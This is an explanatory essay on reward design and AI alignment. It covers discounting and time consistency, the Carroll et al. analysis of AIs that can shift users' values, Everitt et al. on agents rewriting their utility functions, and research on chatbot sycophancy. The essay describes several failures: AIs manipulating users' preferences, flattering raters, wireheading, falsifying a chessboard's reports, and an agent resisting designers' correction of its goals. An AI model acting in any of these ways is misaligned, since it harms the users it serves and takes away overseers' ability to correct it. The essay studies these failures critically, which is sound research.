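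Some reasonable goals violate the axioms. Suppose a robot may break at most one ball on average and should otherwise place as many as possible. With plan $A$ it places 5 balls and breaks 0.5 on average, and with plan $B$ it places 9 and breaks 1.5. $B$ exceeds the limit, so the robot should prefer $A$. Now suppose we toss a coin and cancel the job if it lands heads. With $A$ the robot then places 2.5 balls and breaks 0.25 on average, and with $B$ it places 4.5 and breaks 0.75. Both plans are now within the limit, so the robot should prefer $B$, and this reversal violates Independence. Bowling and his co-authors make the same point with a more abstract example.

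The fifth axiom fails when the value of an event depends on what came before it. Suppose the robot has red and blue balls and should place one of each. Blue is better after a red ball, and red is better after a blue one. No factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference, so no reward that depends only on the latest transition will work. The usual solution is to let the robot observe the colour of the first ball, so that the latest transition includes the relevant part of the past. A robot whose goal was based on Velleman's view of a life would also need to observe the relevant part of its past, but that might include far more than a colour.

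*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that anyone who writes down a reward has already accepted several strong axioms. The completeness axiom rules out a goal with two aims that can't be compared, and the axioms together rule out values that can't be measured on one scale. If a designer thinks justice and mercy can't be measured on one scale, a single reward can't express both.

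One more assumption connects histories to plans. Bowling and his co-authors count one plan as better than another if, from some step onwards, it is always ahead. This lets us compare plans that never end. For example, the time integral is infinite both for a robot that fills its bucket today and for one that fills it in a year, but the first stays ahead. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that this assumption is a separate choice, and that researchers have not fully explored the alternatives.

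### Two goals with different discounts

A robot may also have to combine several goals, each expressed as a discounted sum of rewards. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that adding these sums does not combine the goals consistently when their discount rates differ.

In his example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5, and the agent discounts play by 0.5 a day. A day of work earns 0.3, with a discount of 0.9. Adding the two returns gives:

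| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and intends to start working tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again, and it ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

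No choice of fixed weights solves this in general. Suppose the agent gives the goals weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the values of tomorrow's prospects for each goal. Seen from today, tomorrow contributes $w_1\gamma_1V_1+w_2\gamma_2V_2$. If the agent is to agree tomorrow with the plan it makes today, this has to equal $\gamma\,(w_1V_1+w_2V_2)$ for some common discount $\gamma$. For that to hold whatever $V_1$ and $V_2$ are, we need

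$$\gamma_1=\gamma_2=\gamma .$$

The weighted sum follows, by a theorem of Harsanyi's, from the axioms for choice under risk and the condition that the agent is indifferent between two prospects whenever they are equally good for each of its goals. Pitis concludes that an agent can't satisfy these conditions and also stick to its plans unless its goals have equal discounts or its rewards depend on the past. A designer could get unequal discounts by accident, for example by discounting one goal per step and the other per second.

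The solution is for the agent to multiply each goal's weight by that goal's discount after each day. If both weights start at 1, they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work on the second day. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing one more day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. It needs to remember only one extra number per goal, not its whole history.

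But keeping to the plan means that every later choice is based on the first day's preferences. Pitis thinks this is a poor way to make decisions over a long future, in which preferences change and later generations have their own. He proposes a compromise he calls historical discounting, in which the weights return to the current ones, slowly if a parameter $\eta$ is near 1 and immediately if it is 0.

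He tests it on a case where, over the first ten steps, the agent comes to value playing only once in a while. If the agent always follows its current weights ($\eta=0$), it plays for five steps and later plays every tenth step, a plan worth 2.635 by the first day's preferences. If it never gives up its first plan ($\eta=1$), it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200. With $\eta=0.98$, it plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every tenth step. This is worth 3.198, almost as much as keeping the first plan, because the first day's preferences give so little weight to anything 50 steps away. If the first day's discounts were closer to 1, letting later preferences take over would reduce this value more.

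## What an AI does when it can change the values it is scored by

The bucket robot can't change what earns it a point, but an AI that works for people can, because its score depends on what they want and its actions can affect that. Suppose Alice has health problems and asks an AI assistant to refuse her any unhealthy food from now on. Later, she tells it to disregard that and order her a burger. An assistant that only has to satisfy her could help her keep to her diet, or it could talk her out of worrying about her health, which may be easier and would leave her just as satisfied.

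In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight rules for choosing which of a person's valuations an AI should maximise when it can influence those valuations. They find that each rule either rewards influence that seems undesirable or keeps the AI from doing much at all.

### A model of a user who can change

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions the AI can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward MDP, in which the reward function can change. They write $\theta$ for the user's "cognitive state", which covers everything that affects how the user judges the AI's behaviour,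 such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each action affects both the next state of the world and the next $\theta$.

Let $v_\theta(t)$ be the score that the user in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to what happens at step $t$. This score is defined for every $\theta$ and every step, including steps at which the user was in a different state, just as each of Bob's two valuations covered all of his stamps. Someone therefore has to decide which $\theta$ to use for scoring each step, even if $\theta$ is treated as part of the state of the world in an ordinary MDP with a single reward function.

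This decision matters only when no single policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best by every valuation the user might come to have. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.

### Turning Victor into a conspiracy theorist

Their main example has a user called Bob, whom we will call Victor to keep him apart from the stamp collector. At each step, the AI can show Victor conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his natural outlook. He scores the AI's actions as follows:

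| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Victor with his natural outlook | 10 | −100 |
| Victor as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Whether Victor wants to see this material depends on his outlook, not on whether he would enjoy it at the time. He wants to see it when he is a conspiracy theorist, but not when he has his natural outlook.

Now let the AI maximise concurrent valuation, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. If it shows Victor conspiracy theories at each of $H$ steps, it loses 100 at the first step and earns 100 at every later one. Doing nothing earns 10 a step. Influencing him is better when

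$$-100+100\,(H-1)>10\,H,$$

that is, when $H$ is greater than about 2.2. Over two steps, influence earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, influence earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30. An AI that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore turn Victor into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects strongly at the start.

The totals for five steps show how much depends on who does the scoring:

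| Valuation | Do nothing for five steps | Influence Victor at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Natural outlook | 50 | −500 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −500 | 500 |
| Concurrent | 50 | 300 |

Carroll and colleagues treat the numbers as evaluations of the AI's behaviour, which a system has learned from Victor's feedback. If the numbers measured how good each moment feels to him, it would be fair to defend the result by saying that he is better off at 300 than at 50. It's much less clear that an AI benefits someone by changing him so that he rates it more highly.

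### Eight ways to choose the valuation

The rules closest to the ones we tried on Bob's stamps are the real-time, initial and final objectives:

$$U_{\text{RT}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}v_{\theta_t}(t),\qquad U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}v_{\theta_0}(t),\qquad U_{\text{final}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}v_{\theta_H}(t).$$

The user starts in cognitive state $\theta_0$, is in $\theta_t$ at step $t$, and ends in $\theta_H$. Bob applied these rules to a history he couldn't change, but an AI can choose the history, and therefore $\theta_t$ and $\theta_H$.

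Two more of the paper's examples help to compare the rules. Derek, a variation on Parfit's poet, has a great ambition to write poetry but does nothing about it. An AI could motivate him, but he would hate the life of a poet. In the other example, a recommender can show news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a better score at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, and showing news counts as doing nothing. According to Carroll and colleagues, the best policies are:

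| Objective | Victor | Derek | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Influence him | Leave him alone | News, with clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Influence him | Motivate him until the last step | News |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Motivate him | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Motivate him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
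| Myopic | Leave him alone | Motivate him | Clickbait |
| Unambiguous desirability | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

The eighth objective, privileged reward, scores every step by one valuation that the designer considers correct. Its result depends entirely on which valuation the designer picks.

**Final valuation**, usually justified on the grounds that people judge better in hindsight, gives the AI even more reason to influence people than concurrent valuation does, because the user's initial objections don't count at all. Victor's AI would do best to influence him even with one step rather than three, since influencing him earns 100 by the valuation he ends up with and leaving him alone earns 10. Alice's assistant would likewise do best to soothe her fears about her health, since she would be truly satisfied afterwards.

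Under initial valuation, an AI scores outcomes by the values a person starts with and ignores every later change. This gives the AI no reason to change Victor's values, but only because he starts with his natural outlook. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him one, and if he came to his senses, it would influence him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Updating the AI with Victor's latest preferences from time to time wouldn't necessarily help, because he would ask it to keep doing the same thing.

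They also describe how lock-in could arise in a cooperative cooking game in which a player comes to prefer whichever task they do. If the player at first cares only about serving finished dishes, a robot that maximises the player's initial valuation would stop them from picking up an onion, in case they came to enjoy it. A robot that maximises concurrent valuation would block the plates until the player gave up and started on the onions, because each dish needs three onions and so someone who likes delivering onions has more to enjoy.

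An AI that maximises a person's initial valuation can even have a reason to change it. In another of their examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, and he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. If the AI makes him anxious about dehydration, he will aim for three units and drink two. This raises his score under his initial valuation from −1 to 0, the best possible, but he scores −5 under his new valuation because he is anxious and still misses his target. The AI does the same kind of thing to Derek, who scores −10 at every step once he is an unhappy poet.

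The AI could instead update its objective over time, planning the whole future at each step according to the user's values at that step. This resembles PlatypusNinja's advice to use current values for every decision. Under this rule, the AI would motivate Derek until he became a poet and then stop. That spares him years of misery, but the rule is time-inconsistent, and the AI would still supply conspiracy theories to a user who is already a conspiracy theorist.

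**Natural shifts.** This objective uses the valuations that the user would have had without the AI:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta}P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\text{AI does nothing})\;v_\theta(t).$$

This objective allows people to change their minds, and the AI can't raise its score by making users easier to please, since its actions don't affect the weights. But the AI can still manipulate people. Suppose Victor would have probability $p$ of being a conspiracy theorist at some step without the AI. At that step, showing him conspiracy theories scores $-100(1-p)+100p$ and doing nothing scores $10(1-p)-100p$. Showing them is better once $p$ exceeds 110/310, or about 35 per cent, so the AI could convert him even if he would probably have kept his natural outlook. The AI also gains no score for helping someone reach better values than they would have reached alone.

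The constrained real-time objective maximises concurrent valuation but allows only policies under which the user's valuations develop as they would have without the AI. This rules out influence by definition, and in most of the paper's examples it also prevents the AI from doing anything. Under the myopic objective, the AI optimises only one step ahead. This protects Victor, because the first step of influence lowers the score by 100, but it doesn't protect anyone from clickbait, which raises the score immediately.

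**Unambiguous desirability.** Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is to allow influence only if every valuation the user could have agrees that it is no worse than inaction. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total under policy $\pi$ when $\theta$ scores every step, and let $\pi_0$ be the policy of doing nothing. The condition is

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_0)\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

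Among the policies that pass, the AI chooses one that can't be improved under any valuation without making it worse under another. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the aspiring cook and Taylor the aspiring teacher would rank the careers differently, but both would agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst. So the AI may encourage either career.

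This objective never adds together one person's scores at different times, so it doesn't need to put the valuations on a common scale. But it rules out any course of action that even one possible valuation scores below doing nothing. If the AI influences Victor at $k$ of five steps, the total by his natural outlook is $50-110k$, which is below 50 for any $k$ above zero, so the AI has to do nothing. An AI that was a good teacher or therapist would also have to do nothing if its pupil or patient would at first resent being pushed.

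It can also be unclear what doing nothing means. A recommender has to recommend something, and Carroll and colleagues admit that treating news recommendations as inaction is somewhat arbitrary. A designer who treated clickbait as the default would get a different comparison.

### Planning further ahead

Victor's AI needed a horizon of three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result. Their theorem covers finite settings without chance events, where the user has two possible valuations and a particular action permanently switches the user from one to the other. If the best average score per step that the AI can get after the switch is higher than the best it can get without ever switching, then over a sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises concurrent valuation makes the switch.

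The reason is that the AI has to pay for the switch only once, while the gain recurs at every later step. If it loses 1,000 units on the way and then earns one unit more per step, it comes out ahead after a thousand steps. (Victor recovers when the AI stops, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to him, but his case works in the same way.)

Discounting limits this effect. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ per step, influencing Victor forever is worth $-100+100\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and doing nothing is worth $10/(1-\gamma)$, so influence is better only if $\gamma$ is above 0.55. Most agents that plan any distance ahead have a much higher $\gamma$, so they would still choose to influence him.

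A short horizon can prevent some kinds of influence. An AI trained on only the next five steps of reward can't learn a method of persuasion that takes ten, and influence that lowers reward at first has less time to make up the loss. But a short horizon also leaves out the long-term harm of influence, as it does with clickbait. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon may remove the incentive for clickbait but create one for addictive habits, which take longer to form.

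Influence can also be worthwhile only over a middle range of horizons. In one constructed case, doing nothing yields 1 at each step. Influence yields −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on into negative numbers. Over five steps, influence totals 4, against 5 for doing nothing. Over six steps, it totals 10, against 6. It stays ahead through fifteen steps, but at sixteen doing nothing is better again.

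It can be difficult to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a recommender always picks the video that it predicts will lead to the most watch time over the whole session. If engineers keep retraining the predictions on data from the recommender's latest version, each round improves its policy for the whole session. With accurate enough predictions, the recommender ends up with the policy that deliberate long-term planning would have found, even though it seems to plan only one video ahead.

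### How much depends on the numbers

We can replace Victor's scores with letters to see which of them matter. Let influence cost $c$ at the first step and earn $g$ at every later step, while doing nothing earns $b$ per step. Provided $g$ is greater than $b$, influence is better when

$$H>\frac{c+g}{g-b}.$$

The strength of Victor's first objection matters less than one might expect. If it were ten times as strong ($c=1{,}000$), the AI would influence him over 13 steps instead of three. With $c=1{,}000{,}000$, the AI would need 11,113 steps, which would take about a year if each step is one recommended video and he watches thirty a day.

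The comparison between $g$ and $b$ matters far more. Suppose we divide all of the converted Victor's scores by 20, so that he gives 5 for conspiracy theories and −5 for nothing. He would still make the same choices, but $g$ would now be less than $b$, so the AI would leave him alone over any horizon. So whether concurrent valuation favours influence depends on how we put his two valuations on a common scale, which is the problem we had with old Bob and new Bob.

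The choice of zero can have an even stranger effect. In this example from the paper, both of the user's valuations prefer that the AI do nothing:

| | AI does nothing | AI influences the user |
|---|---|---|
| Original valuation | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced valuation | 25 | 20 |

Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15 by concurrent valuation. Influencing the user twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the AI chooses that plan. Yet the plan is 10 units worse than leaving the user alone by both the user's original values and the influenced ones. The AI gains only because the influenced user scores everything higher. If we subtract 20 from both of the influenced user's scores, the preferences stay the same and the AI has no reason to influence anyone.

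If the extra 20 units are real enjoyment, the AI may have a point, since people can be wrong about what would make them happy. If they come from feedback, the influenced user may just be giving higher scores. Carroll and colleagues think the AI should respect a preference that all of the user's valuations share.

One could object that the conspiracy example is rigged, because if being turned into a conspiracy theorist is so terrible, Victor should score it much lower than −100, and lower still when the AI plans further ahead. The paper's reply is that the converted Victor could then raise his scores in response, the natural Victor could lower his again, and neither would ever have a reason to stop. This shows that the two Victors can't set the scores by trying to outbid each other, but not that −100 and 100 are the right numbers.

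Even correct numbers might not be enough to decide what the AI should do. Carroll and colleagues give the same scores as Victor's to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. A personal-trainer app can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Many people would say that the app should nudge Diana and that the recommender should leave Victor alone. No rule based only on the scores and transitions can give both answers, because the two cases are mathematically identical. To tell them apart, a designer needs to know something else, such as whether the change comes from exercise or from misinformation.

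### An AI that can rewrite its own utility function

So far the AI has changed someone else's valuation, but an AI that can edit its program might also change its own utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether it would do so depends on how it evaluates the future.

In their model, an agent does two things at each step. It acts on the world, and it chooses the utility function $u$ that it will have at the next step. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts by $\gamma$ per step. Let $h_k$ be everything that has happened up to step $k$. The authors compare three agents:

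- The **hedonistic** agent maximises $\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_{k+1}(h_k)$. It scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- The **ignorant** agent maximises $\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_t(h_k)$, so it scores the future by its present function. It predicts the future as if it would keep acting on its present policy whatever it did to its own program.
- The **realistic** agent also maximises $\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_t(h_k)$, but it takes into account that a different utility function would make it act differently.

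One example is a chess program that is rewarded for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, 1 unit per step forever is worth 10. Suppose that playing properly earns 0.5 per step, and that a program with its utility stuck at 1 would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 per step by the original utility function.

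| Agent | Predicted value of playing on | Predicted value of the rewrite | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites its utility function |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | May do either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps its utility function |

The hedonistic agent uses concurrent valuation, scoring each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. Everitt and colleagues prove that permanently setting its utility to 1 is always among its best policies, because 1 is the maximum score at every step. After that change, a chess-playing agent has no reason to play well. It might not care whether anyone switches it off, but in the worst case it would care only about surviving to keep receiving the maximum score, and it could be hard to stop.

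The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it could rewrite itself by accident. It would then get 1 by its original utility function, although it predicted 5. The paper predicts this failure in agents that treat themselves as separate from the world and so assume that their actions can't affect their own workings.

The realistic agent may still change its program, for example to make it run faster, but only in ways that don't make its choices worse by its original utility function. A successor that would choose badly in some situation that might arise has a lower expected value than one that would choose well, so an agent that maximises expected value wouldn't select it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also found that an agent won't rewrite its utility function, but assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues don't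 need that assumption, under which even the ignorant agent would leave itself unchanged because it sees no gain in a rewrite.

Being realistic has its own drawbacks, which resemble reward lock-in. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they intended the function to improve as the agent learned more about human values, the agent has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. It may also stop exploring, because trying things out usually lowers expected utility.

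The theorem also doesn't rule out another way for the chess program to cheat. The program could alter the chessboard software to report a win after every game. Its utility function would stay the same, but the information going into it would be false.

All three agents are ideal maximisers that know exactly what each modification would do. The paper warns that designers who build general AI systems with reinforcement learning should take care to avoid hedonistic agents. That precaution is reasonable, but the theorems don't show what training produces. As with the language models that repeated tool calls, training may produce only habits, with no plan to edit anything.

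### Recommenders and chatbots

Carroll and colleagues think companies already use several of the eight objectives without intending to. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning usually gets its reward from engagement, such as clicks. Users click on what they want at that moment, so the system maximises something close to concurrent valuation and has the same kind of incentive as Victor's AI.

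Chatbots are harder to classify. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's replies, and training makes replies like the ones they prefer more likely. Raters judge each reply after reading it, so if we treat every word as a step that might influence the rater, the training objective resembles final valuation. The model then has an incentive to win the rater over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. If we treat the whole reply as one step, the training objective resembles the myopic objective instead.

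Small changes in training could lead to other objectives. Training a chatbot on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every turn of a long conversation would be close to concurrent valuation. Training it on a single rating at the end would be close to final valuation. Learning a user's preferences in advance and then training the chatbot on long simulated conversations would be close to initial valuation. The paper's example of this last case is a therapy chatbot whose user begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if the user would later have come to question them.

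The paper acknowledges that these comparisons rest on strong assumptions. For example, the system must be able to identify someone's cognitive state, and people in the same state must react to the system in the same way. In practice, a reward model combines judgements from many people in many moods. The raters are also often not the people who later use the system, so training may reward influence over raters that has different effects on users. None of the paper's examples measures a real system's effects on people. They show that an objective can reward unwanted influence, but not how often a trained system learns to exert it.

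*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues for a different way of training language models, summarises several recent studies of chatbots and their users. Cheng and co-authors found in 2025 that models protect users' self-image and endorse questionable framings much more often than human respondents do. Such unjustified agreement is called sycophancy. Luettgau and co-authors found that users readily take personal advice from AI assistants, but that their well-being doesn't improve. In 2026, Cheng and co-authors reported that sycophantic models make users more dependent on the system and less willing to act for the good of others.

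The last of these findings is closest to the shift in preferences that worries Carroll and colleagues, because a change in what someone intends to do for others is a change in what they want. But it doesn't show that the models behave this way because changed users give better ratings. Raters may simply like agreement at the time, and dependence may be a side effect. If so, it might be enough for a company to stop rewarding flattery, whereas if the better ratings from changed users are the cause, the company would have to remove the incentive to change them.

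Sycophancy seems to come at least partly from training on approval. OpenAI withdrew updates to its chatbot after they made it too flattering, which Anderson and colleagues take as a sign that the problem isn't a rare accident. They also cite news reports of people who became delusional over days or weeks of conversation while the chatbot kept affirming their story. Some of these people lost sleep and withdrew from friends, and a few ended up in hospital or jail. These reports show what can happen in extreme cases, but not how common it is or how the same people would have fared without the chatbot.

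### Measuring well-being weeks later

Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one optional mode that they train and evaluate for users' long-term well-being. The company would measure what happens over the following days or weeks instead of asking which reply a rater prefers. Possible measures include whether users regret what they did, have made progress towards their goals, or have better relationships or more accurate beliefs. Users could choose between an assistant that does what they ask, one that thinks problems through with them, and a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to explain its objections, and the user could always overrule it.

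Training on later outcomes would help most when a reply feels good but works out badly. Suppose someone asks about a plan to confront their boss. Flattery gets an immediate rating of 9 but leaves them 2 points worse off a month later, while candid advice gets a 6 and leaves them 3 points better off. Training on the later outcome instead of the immediate rating would favour the candid advice over flattery.

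Many other things affect people's well-being over a month, so the effect of a chatbot's advice is hard to measure. If well-being typically varies by 10 points for unrelated reasons and a style of advice changes it by 1 point on average, a company would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups to detect the difference reliably. That is feasible for comparing two versions of a chatbot but far too slow for judging individual replies, and training normally needs feedback on huge numbers of them. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem and warn that training tends to drift towards whatever signal is plentiful. Companies also earn money from continued use, even when a user would be better off talking to the chatbot less.

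A delayed measure still has to use somebody's valuation. If a researcher asks Victor a month later whether he regrets the conspiracy theories, he will say no, because the AI has made him a conspiracy theorist. This is a form of final valuation, so training on it could reward the AI for changing people's minds in lasting ways and discourage changes that wear off. It also relies on memory, and people's overall judgements of past episodes largely ignore how long the episodes lasted.

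Measuring progress towards goals has a different weakness. If the user set the goals beforehand, the measure is closer to initial valuation, and it would lower an assistant's score for helping someone see that a goal was bad. Checking the accuracy of beliefs depends less on what the user currently wants, and it would lower the AI's score in Victor's case. But it wouldn't help decide whether Derek should write poetry.

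A company could require several of these measures to agree before it rewarded a change, a rough version of unambiguous desirability. A coach would pass if it left people with fewer regrets, more progress on their original goals and beliefs that were no less accurate. Alice's assistant would probably fail if it talked her out of her diet, because she would have no regrets but would have made no progress on her original goal. Under the proposal, however, she can overrule the coach, so if she insists on the burger, the choice follows her current valuation.
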